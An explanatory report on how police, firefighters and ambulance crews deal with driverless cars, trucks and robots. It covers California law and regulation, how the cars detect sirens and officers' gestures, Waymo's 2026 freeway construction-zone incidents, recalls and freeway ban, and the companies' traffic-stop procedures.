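# How police and first responders deal with driverless cars, delivery robots and police robots

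## The machines, and what a police command assumes

Police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews increasingly meet machines that move through public places with no human driver or operator present. The most prominent are driverless cars, which operate on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The other machines are driverless trucks, delivery robots, security patrol robots and police forces' own robots. Traffic law and much of police practice developed around a person who can hear an instruction and act on it. When that person is absent, each part of the encounter needs a technical or legal substitute for them.

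An ordinary traffic stop contains most of those parts, and the officer relies on the driver to do a series of things. A patrol officer in California sees a car run a red light, pulls in behind it and switches on the lights and siren. The driver notices, realises that the signal is for her, finds a safe place and pulls over. She waits while the officer walks up, then lowers the window, answers questions and hands over her licence, registration and proof of insurance. The officer writes a citation and she takes it. The officer may also tell her to move her car round the corner if it is blocking a lane, or to turn back and stay out of the street if there is a fire ahead.

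| What the officer wants | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|
| Attention | See the lights or hear the siren, and understand whom they are for |
| A stop | Choose a safe place, pull over and stay there |
| Answers | Talk to the officer and explain what happened |
| Documents | Find the papers and hand them over |
| A citation accepted | Take the notice, then pay or contest it |
| Movement | Drive the car forward, back or away on request |
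| Distance | Leave a closed area, or never enter it |

Under section 2800 of the California Vehicle Code, a person breaks the law by "willfully" disobeying a uniformed peace officer who gives a lawful instruction, by word or by signal, while performing duties under the code. Section 2801 imposes a similar duty to obey firefighters, paid or volunteer, who are wearing their badge or insignia and protecting their crew and equipment.

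The word "willfully" is hard to apply to a driverless car because it describes someone who understood the order and could have obeyed it. A driver who sees an officer's raised hand and keeps going has refused the order. If an automated driving system keeps going, its software may have classed the officer as a pedestrian, in which case nobody has refused. The company may be at fault for how it built the system, but that is a different wrong, perhaps committed months earlier by engineers who never saw the officer.

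Under California's regulations, a robotaxi on a normal trip has no driver. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a "driver" as the natural person who drives or physically controls the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode. A passenger does not qualify, since a passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but has no role in operating it. The regulations define the "manufacturer" as the company that holds the permit, including a firm that fits its technology to another company's vehicle. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is therefore the manufacturer of a Jaguar that it has converted. Since 2026, California officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation.

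### Who owns the machines and who can reach them

The machines differ in how much they do without human help and in where an officer would have to look for the person who can change what they do.

| Machine | Usual owner | What it does without human control | Who can influence it, and from where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | The manufacturer, which runs a fleet | All the driving, within design limits | Company staff at a remote centre |
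| Driverless truck | The developer of the driving system, or a haulier | All the driving, mostly on set freight routes | Remote staff of the developer or haulier |
| Delivery robot | A delivery company | Most travel along the pavement | Remote operators, who help when it is stuck |
| Patrol robot | Its maker, a security firm or a police force | Its rounds of a site, and recording | Staff who watch its cameras |
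| Police robot | A police force | Usually little | An officer with a controller, often nearby |

Ownership of driverless trucks is about to become more complicated. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes two business models at Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks. In one, Aurora holds the operating authority, controls the truck and carries the insurance. In the other, the haulier buys and manages the trucks and subscribes to Aurora's driving system. Aurora plans to start shifting customers to this second model in 2027. An officer at the roadside would then be dealing with a truck that one company owns and another company's software drives.

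Police robots are operated by the police themselves. An officer usually steers the robot by camera from a distance, so an instruction to stop or turn back reaches a person as directly as it would over a radio. The open questions about these robots concern what officers may do with them, above all when a robot carries a weapon. A driverless car, by contrast, chooses its own speed and path from moment to moment. Nobody at the company is steering it, so a phone call to the company does not by itself change the car's course.

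### How much of the driving the system does

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and California's rules for autonomous vehicles cover levels 3, 4 and 5. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

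At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who sits in the driver's seat and can respond to a request to intervene. A car might handle a slow freeway jam while its owner reads a message, then sound an alert when the traffic clears and she has to drive. An officer who stops that car still finds someone behind the wheel. A level 4 system needs no such person, because it can stop the car safely by itself if it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. Robotaxis work this way. A level 5 system would drive without human help on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage, whereas the robotaxi services of late 2026 keep to bounded areas.

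Driver-assistance products, such as the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) package that Tesla sells to private owners, fall below level 3 and leave the human responsible for the driving. Tesla also uses the Model Y, an ordinary family car, in its robotaxi fleet, so an officer cannot tell from the car's shape whether anyone inside is responsible for driving it.

The operational design domain of a level 3 or level 4 system is the set of roads, areas, hours and weather conditions in which it is designed to work. One system's domain might be the surface streets of a single city, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed so that they cannot operate in autonomous mode outside the domain the manufacturer has disclosed. This is a sensible safety rule, but it means that a driverless car may be unable to drive itself onto an unfamiliar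 road when an officer waves it there, as a human driver would. The regulators anticipated a similar problem with heavy trucks. Driverless trucks must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on direct routes between places such as depots and fuelling stations, or when first responders direct them there.

When a trip cannot safely continue, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which the California regulations define as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A robotaxi with a failed sensor might signal, pull over to the kerb and stop. A car stopped in a traffic lane can also meet the definition, even though it may block a fire engine.

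California uses a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for the more troublesome outcome, in which a car stops in an active travel lane and stays there until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on site or remotely. The California State Assembly staff's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that such stops had become common and that the department had been learning of them only from social media and news reports. Some were caused deliberately, as in 2023, when activists disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Manufacturers must now report each immobilization, including how many minutes it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

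### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

Two kinds of remote worker can affect a driverless car, and the difference matters to anyone trying to give the car an order. A remote assistant gives the system information, advice or a revised goal, but does not steer or brake. For example, if a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van with its hazard lights on, the assistant looks at the camera images, judges that the van is parked and tells the system that it may go round. The system still works out the path, checks for oncoming traffic and turns the wheels. A remote driver does part or all of the driving in real time.

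An officer's order to "back up three feet" is therefore carried out differently in the two cases. A remote driver can put the car into reverse, but a remote assistant has to turn the request into a goal the system accepts, and the system then has to find a way of reaching it that its software treats as safe. California now requires both kinds of worker to be able to follow first responders' instructions, immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop. Both need a valid driving licence, but the department has confirmed to the California State Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts, so the person taking the officer's instruction may be in another country, outside the officer's jurisdiction.

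### Who regulates what

No single authority in the United States governs all of this. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with the vehicle as a product. It investigates defects, oversees recalls and collects crash reports. In 2023, for example, it opened an investigation into hard braking by cars of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, after rear-end collisions. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled the software. Companies reported 927 crashes to the agency in the year before the Assembly's hearing of June 2026. This count includes crashes regardless of fault, and most of the injuries recorded since 2021 were minor.

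States decide which companies may operate autonomous vehicles on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also allow the department to restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorisation. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state's motor vehicle department issues, restricts and revokes authorisations, while the Department of Public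 Safety and local police enforce traffic law on the road.

In California, another regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, approves paid passenger service. Cities cannot issue or deny permits themselves. In January 2023, when San Francisco's transportation authority wanted to keep Waymo from operating commercially throughout the city, it had to write to the commission asking it to reject the application. City police can still enforce traffic law, and local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area.

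Cruise's last months as a driverless operator in California show how the powers interact. In August 2023 the commission approved round-the-clock commercial service. Within days Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and hit a fire engine. The motor vehicle department was reluctant to shut the company down, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily agreed to halve the fleet that the commission had just allowed to expand. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The department then took away Cruise's permit, following claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging.

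### How many there are

Waymo is the largest American operator. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that it had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, added an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Sources count the places Waymo serves differently. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave 14 cities in early September, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave 15 metropolitan areas in October. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company began adding that coverage later in October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and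 the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. Bloomberg estimated that at the start of September it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). The Los Angeles service area covered about 310 square kilometres and the Phoenix area about 900. On those rough figures, a patrol officer in the Los Angeles service area worked among about five times as many Waymos per square kilometre as one in Phoenix.

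The size of Tesla's fleet is harder to establish. Texas had 1,507 driverless vehicles from Tesla and 1,321 from Waymo on its register in mid-November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). But a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities total about 500 cars, compared with the 1,321 registered eleven weeks later. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cited a partly crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 cars in Tesla's whole fleet in December, which is lower than the number on the Texas register alone.

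Just over half of the Teslas on that register are Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer who needs one moved cannot get in and drive it. Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas at the start of December and were due to start in Miami on the 10th.

There are fewer driverless trucks. Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and the company planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). California issued its first truck-testing permits only in August, to Aurora and Kodiak. During testing, a safety driver must stay behind the wheel (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union had already sued to repeal the rules allowing the permits, arguing that the state had not properly studied the rules' economic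 impact or the risk to other road users.

For an officer on the road, the variety of driverless vehicles may matter as much as their number. Companies write first responder interaction plans, which tell police, fire and ambulance crews how to approach, contact, disable and move driverless vehicles. In February 2026 the Texas state police listed 18 such plans from 16 companies on their page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Zoox had one plan for its robotaxi and another for its test fleet, and Torc, a truck developer, had one for its 2023 trucks and another for later ones.

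## How a driverless car detects and obeys signals from an officer

A driverless car responds to a police signal only after several pieces of software have processed it. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, describe the usual design. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the objects around the car. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software chooses a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control software steers, brakes or accelerates to follow it. Some newer systems replace several of these stages with one trained model. In either design, a failure at any point can keep the car from obeying a signal. The cameras may miss an officer's raised hand, or the car may detect it but give more weight to something else when choosing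 a path.

### Sirens and flashing lights

When a robotaxi is about to enter a junction, its external microphones can pick up the siren of a fire engine coming up a side street before any camera has a view of the fire engine. Software can learn from recordings to tell a siren from horns and engine noise by the regular rise and fall of its pitch.

The software finds a siren's direction by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. If two microphones are a distance *d* apart on either side of the roof, sound from a siren at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches the nearer one earlier by *d* sin θ / *c*, where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If they are 1.5 metres apart, sound from a siren directly to the left reaches the left microphone about 4.4 milliseconds before the right. Two microphones are not enough, because sound from straight ahead and sound from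 straight behind both reach the two microphones at the same time. Pitch can indicate movement, since the siren of a vehicle approaching at 30 metres per second sounds about 10 per cent higher than it would at rest. However, buildings reflect the sound, so a siren can seem to come from the wrong street.

Cameras can then look for flashing emergency lights to confirm what the microphones picked up. A single image may catch the lights while they are off, so the software has to compare a series of images to find the flashing pattern. It also has to distinguish them from brake lights, shop signs and the amber beacons of a tow truck. Once the emergency vehicle is in view, radar and lidar measure its distance and speed.

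A siren doesn't identify the car it is meant for. A human driver works that out from the situation, and a driverless car's software has to infer it from the emergency vehicle's position and movement. A robotaxi can usually keep driving if an ambulance is on the far side of a divided road, but it should move over if the ambulance is behind it in the same lane. If a patrol car stays behind the robotaxi after it has moved over, the officer is probably trying to stop it.

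The planner can slow the car to let the emergency vehicle through, pull over to the kerb, or stop where the car is. The best choice depends on the road, since pulling over is no help if the kerb lane is the only one the fire engine can use. The software also needs to recognise when the signal has ended. Waymo issued a recall over that problem in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the law allowed, while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

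### Gestures, cones and patrol cars used as barriers

Traffic law specifies how drivers must respond to a siren, so engineers can plan for it. Hand signals, cones and patrol cars parked across a lane are harder to plan for, because officers use them to replace the normal rules on a stretch of road, often with little warning.

| Signal | What the normal rules suggest | What the officer wants |
|---|---|---|
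| An officer waves traffic through a red light | Wait for green | Go now |
| An officer holds traffic at a green light | Go | Wait |
| Cones or flares close a lane that the map shows as open | Follow the lane | Leave the lane |
| Tape runs across a street | Carry on, if the sensors miss the tape | Stop or turn back |
| A patrol car stands across a lane | Go round it, as with any stopped vehicle | Stay behind it |
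| Patrol cars weave slowly across a freeway | Overtake through a free lane | Stay behind them |

Officers directing traffic rarely appear in the data that engineers use to train driving software. A robotaxi passes traffic lights all day but seldom meets an officer who is overruling one. The few recorded examples also vary widely, since one officer may signal with a whistle and white gloves and another with a torch in the rain.

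It is often unclear whom an officer's gesture is for. An officer beckoning from the middle of a junction may be signalling to the robotaxi, the bus beside it or a pedestrian at the kerb. Human drivers work this out by making eye contact and watching other drivers. The car's software first has to identify the person as an officer, then determine which way the officer is facing and which lane the arm is pointing at.

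The third difficulty is that a road closure can conflict with the car's map. Many driverless cars carry a detailed map of lanes and traffic lights, which helps them in ordinary traffic. When cones close a lane, the map contradicts the camera images, and the software needs a rule for choosing between them. The software can detect a single cone fairly easily, but it also has to recognise that the whole row marks a closure, and the gaps between cones may be wide enough for a car. Tape is so thin that it returns few laser pulses. A stationary patrol car is easy to detect but ambiguous, because the right response to a stationary vehicle is normally to go round it.

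Driverless cars can learn about some planned closures from published data. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format in which road authorities publish lane closures and detours for software to read. Tandon and colleagues note that coverage is limited because each local authority has to take part. The data is also of little use when an officer closes a lane on the spot.

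Measurements of gesture recognition are encouraging but limited. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that used a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition software, to read the gestures of authorised traffic controllers. It was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. A car travels about 23 feet in that time at 25 miles per hour and about 60 feet at 65, so the delay is manageable on a city street. The error rate is more worrying. The system got about one gesture in 33 wrong, and an officer at a busy junction may signal to that many cars within a few minutes.

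The test also took place under controlled conditions, with a limited set of standard gestures. The system's performance in smoke, in bad weather or with the officer partly hidden is unknown, so it would probably achieve less than 97 per cent in the street. Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a model of language, are better at interpreting the context of a scene, but Tandon and colleagues cite research that found these models still interpret pedestrians' moving gestures poorly.

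Some robotaxis already respond to police gestures on the road. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, confirmed this in an independent review of first responder procedures. Such a review can show that a car is able to respond, but not how often it fails. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026, partly because of how they handled intersections where a person was directing traffic.

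The technology for following spoken orders is at an earlier stage. Researchers have built datasets, among them Talk2Car and doScenes, that pair instructions such as "pull over at the curb" with images and other data from road scenes. Models trained on them can identify the object an instruction refers to and plan a path from the words. But researchers did most of this work in simulated or restricted settings, and current systems largely treat instructions as valid and clear. They may not be at a crash, where one officer may shout "go back" while another waves the car forward.

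### When an unsure car should stop

Any of these signals can leave the software uncertain, and a driverless car usually responds to uncertainty by seeking a minimal risk condition, which means stopping. Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping is not always safe where people are controlling the road. It makes the car less likely to hit something, but it relies on everyone else being able to work around a stationary vehicle. At an emergency, officers may need a lane clear within seconds. If a driverless car has stopped in it, someone has to leave other work to contact the company or take over the car. Tandon and colleagues want cars to be able to recognise authority, follow gestures and speech, and take guidance from remote staff, so that stopping is no longer the only fallback.

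The evidence is a list of 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Stopped cars also delayed police and ambulance crews.

These cases show that a stop can cause harm, but not how often. Five of the 11 come from one California Assembly committee hearing in 2024, and there is no count of the stops that did no harm or prevented a crash. The authors call the list a small sample. In four of the 11, the problem was that the car moved, so making cars less ready to stop would not have helped. One car drove away from officers during a traffic stop and another crept forward after an officer had walked away from it. Others drove through emergency scenes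 and into fallen wires, and one dragged a pedestrian.

Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A car that obeys a prankster's signal to go may drive into crossing traffic, which is much worse than losing some time or holding up traffic by obeying a false signal to stop. It would therefore make sense to require much stronger evidence for "go" than for "stop". Tandon and colleagues propose a way to allow this, in which perception software would give the planner separate confidence estimates for the gesture and for the person's authority.

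Hogan raises two more problems. Something such as a passing bus may block the car's view of the officer, and the software then has to remember the instruction. An officer may also divert traffic onto a highway that the robotaxi isn't allowed to use. Since November 2026, a driverless Waymo in California may have to either disobey an officer or break a restriction on the company's permit by following the officer's directions onto a freeway.

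Remote staff can resolve some of these doubts by looking at the camera images, but this takes time. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any one time. That may be enough for scattered problems, but when many cars stop at once, some will have to wait. Remote driving would give a person more direct control, but it would also make a delay or a lost connection more dangerous. This evidence suggests that it matters more for cars to choose better places to stop, and for somebody to be able to move them quickly, than for cars to stop less often. In most of the freeway incidents of 2026, by contrast, cars kept going when they should have slowed down or stayed back.

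### Closed freeway lanes in April and May 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), citing an article in The Verge, recounts that the industry had long expected freeways to be easier than other roads because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic. But freeway roadworks combine high speeds with cones, temporary signs and people on foot.

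The first recorded cases of Waymo cars entering closed construction zones were in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more such events followed on 19 April. From 20 April, an internal Waymo safety committee reviewed these events and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

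On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The error differed from the one in Phoenix, where the cars had missed the signs at the ramp. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, wrote in posts quoted by SFist (2026) that it reached a closed section of road and then sped up to highway speed among construction trucks. He wrote that it "blasted through cones" and that police chased it. He said that sirens were audible in his video and that he and his girlfriend had thought they were about to die. He later told reporters that the trouble began as the car approached a lane merge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

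This account comes from a frightened passenger, and Waymo's recall report doesn't mention a chase. But the report confirms his main point, that cars entered the zone through the cones and could drive there at speed. If officers were following with their sirens on, the car failed to respond to both the cones and the sirens. SFist also reported that Slade's second video showed a remote operator taking over before the car began to behave strangely.

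Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It said its cars safely get through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Seven failures in a day would be a small share of that, but the figure does not separate freeways from city streets, where speeds are lower and mistakes are easier to correct. The failures also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver misreading the cones does not make the next driver more likely to do so.

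### Recall 26E035 and the June software

On 8 June Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which were all the cars that had its fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owned the whole fleet and the remedy was new software, so nobody had to bring a car to a garage.

The report gives two causes for the defect. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a failure of perception. At other times it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which is a failure of planning that better cameras would not correct. For example, a car might have moved through a gap in the cones to avoid a merging lorry because the planner rated the lorry as the greater danger.

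NHTSA's first version of the report, dated 17 June, only outlined the remedy. According to the 2 July version, the new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. Slowing down is a sensible compromise between driving on and stopping abruptly among lorries, and it gives a remote assistant more time to help.

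Another change made the software respond better to authorised emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". That would address what Slade described, but as worded it did not cover patrol cars controlling a stretch of freeway with no construction.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. According to its report, its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported on 29 July that the return was just starting. The 25 June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

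### Three cars on US 101 and a traffic break on I-280

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that recorded at least eight more incidents after the remedy, between 1 October and 6 November, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The state became involved because of an incident on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

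Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Wilkins writes that three cars entered a lane closed with cones a few days later. This may be the Burlingame incident with a different date, or it may be a second incident, which would mean that the new software had failed within days.

Also on Friday 6 November, a Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass. The traffic behind them slows or stops, leaving an empty stretch of road ahead where crews can work. Officers were using this one to clear debris from the northbound lanes near John Daly Boulevard.

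Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the incident from a video filmed in the first row of waiting cars. The Waymo approached the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Several officers then moved their cars to block it, one swerving into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the line. Hogan writes that the car "tried to blow right by", but the hesitation Potter describes suggests that its planning software was testing whether it could use the gap rather than racing through it.

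Potter reports that the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. The officers therefore controlled the car the only way they could, by blocking its path. That worked because there were several of them. Hogan has seen a single patrol car hold back six lanes of traffic, and an officer doing this alone could not block a driverless car without letting other traffic past. A car that got through would reach people clearing the road who believed no traffic was coming.

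A traffic break is hard for software to handle because there are no cones or signs, and the map shows an open freeway. The patrol cars have their lights on, but a driverless car could obey a rule to keep clear of emergency vehicles by going round them. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before he moved to California, but when he first met one he stayed behind the officer, reasoning that someone swerving with lights on did not want to be overtaken. For the Waymo, too, the safe response was to stay behind the patrol cars and stop with the other traffic. The incident therefore supports Tandon and colleagues' point that cars need to recognise authority, but not their doubts about stopping.

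### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, using its new power to limit a permit without suspending it. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The department did not announce the restriction until 17 November, in an email, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

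The finding rests on the construction zones, but Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the department, told the public broadcaster KQED that the traffic break had also contributed to the order (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He added that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the entries of 18 May. The repetition was important to the department's case because Waymo had already had one chance to correct the fault.

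Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the state's order did not apply. This was the company's second national pause in six months. Freeway service had covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo continued to carry passengers on surface streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

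Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description is hard to reconcile with the company's own recall report, which lists 13 entries into construction zones in April and May, or with the incidents that followed in October and November. The total is still small for a service that provides more than half a million rides a week. But nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many freeway closures its cars handled correctly.

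Waymo's general safety record is much better. Over more than 270 million miles to the end of June, the company reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents these figures with a caution from Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the software and the cars keep changing, so past results may be a poor guide to today's system. The figures also count only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives through a work zone or past a police line without hitting anyone. Waymo's crash record is therefore compatible with the department's concerns about the hazard.

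To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This requirement is broader than the June remedy, which improved the response to emergency vehicles only around construction. The department will review the company's corrective measures and can keep the restriction if it finds them inadequate. It has not said how long the review will take.

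On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Wilkins, the recalls cover more than 4,400 cars. The remedy is again a software update, so the cars stayed in service on surface streets, where they are more likely to meet an officer directing traffic. Planetizen reported on 30 November that Waymo's freeway rides were still suspended in all its markets.

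## A traffic stop with nobody in the driver's seat

Once a driverless car has pulled over, the officer has to find out whether it will stay there and whom to talk to. The manufacturer's first responder interaction plan is supposed to cover both. Waymo wrote its first guide for police and fire crews in 2018, before it opened its robotaxi service (Waymo, 2024). California has required a plan from every driverless operator since that year, according to the California State Assembly staff's paper.

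The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require much more detail. A plan must now explain how to approach the car, how to tell whether it is in autonomous mode, how to switch that mode off and how to check that it is off. It must also give a telephone number for remote staff and say where to find the registration, permit and proof of insurance. Plans for heavy trucks must also describe how the truck will behave at a roadside inspection. The manufacturer must review its plan at least once a year and update it to reflect incidents involving first responders, including traffic stops. Police and fire agencies must receive the plan's web address at least ten business days before driverless testing starts in their area.

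### Waymo's instructions for a stop

Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) covers the company's Jaguar I-PACE. Waymo designed the car to pull over at a safe place when it detects a police vehicle behind it with flashing lights, and to stay there for the whole stop. The guide's instructions for an officer on foot amount to five steps.

1. Check that the car is in Park. The officer approaches from the driver's side and looks for a "P" on the instrument display or a red "P" on the gear control. The car will not drive itself in Park, with the parking brake on, with a door open or after an airbag has gone off.
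2. Open a door and leave it open. Waymo staff can unlock the doors remotely. The guide reserves breaking a window for emergencies in which someone has to get in, or air the cabin, at once.
3. Reach a Waymo representative. The officer can phone a 24-hour hotline or press one of the buttons on the steering wheel, unless staff have already called the car. Waymo asks callers for their name, their agency, the licence plate and the location.
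4. Find the papers. Containers on both front sun visors hold identical sets of the owner's details, registration and proof of insurance.
5. Release the car. The representative asks the officer to confirm that it may continue on its own.

An officer who only wants to report a traffic violation does not need to switch off autonomous mode. The start button and gear control do not respond while that mode is on, so an officer who does need to switch it off has to ask the representative to authorise manual mode and may have to prove his or her identity. The officer can then check that manual mode is on by trying to change gear. Waymo still recommends wheel chocks at that point, since any car can roll.

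Opening a door is therefore the only reliable way for an officer to control the car without Waymo's help. If the doors are locked, the officer must get the company to unlock them or break a window. The guide dates from December 2024, before the current contact rules, but California now regulates both the hotline and the voice link it describes.

### Differences between companies

The steps in a traffic stop depend on the make of car. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a Model Y with ordinary controls. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a vehicle with no steering wheel and an identical front and rear, so there is no driver's window to approach.

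| | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that the car will not drive itself | "P" on the display or gear control | Hazard lights at about twice the usual rate, and no blue steering-wheel icon on the screen | Service bay lights unlit, orange or purple; green means autonomous |
| Voice link | In the cabin, by buttons on the steering wheel | In the cabin; the car starts the call itself when it stops | On the outside of the doors |
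| Papers | On both front sun visors | In the glove box, which staff can open remotely | Inside the charging-port door, which staff can unlock remotely |

Training sessions may give too little attention to the lights, which can mislead officers if they fail. Tesla tells officers to assume that the car is in autonomous mode unless the hazard lights are flashing fast, so if the lights fail, officers will make the safer assumption. On a Zoox, unlit indicators mean that autonomous mode is off, so a car with failed lights would look safe to approach. Zoox advises officers to phone if they need more certainty than the lights provide.

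Tesla describes a car that is flashing its hazard lights fast after a stop as "parked and safe to approach". But its cars also flash fast when they lose their connection or have a hardware fault, while they are still looking for a place to stop. Tesla also recommends phoning before approaching, and warns that a motionless car may still be in autonomous mode until a representative has given the all-clear. It seems sensible to treat fast flashing on a parked car as a good sign, but still to phone before approaching.

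Tesla's procedure for a stop begins much as it would with a human driver. The officer pulls up behind, turns on the lights and siren and waits for the car to park. The front windows roll down and a support call begins. If the call fails, the officer can touch a support icon on the screen or phone. Tesla then wants the officer to ask for the car to be immobilised. The officer is also meant to "cage" the car with obstacles on every side that its cameras can see, chock the wheels and open a door. A lone officer making a routine stop is unlikely to do all of that. When the stop is over, the officer removes the obstacles and tells support. The car stays where it is until a Tesla representative moves it or restarts autonomous mode.

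Zoox asks officers to treat anyone inside its vehicles as a passenger who cannot speak for the company. Its remote operators can play recorded messages through outside speakers, including announcements that the vehicle won't move or is about to move. These messages partly replace the small signals that an officer and a driver exchange through a window.

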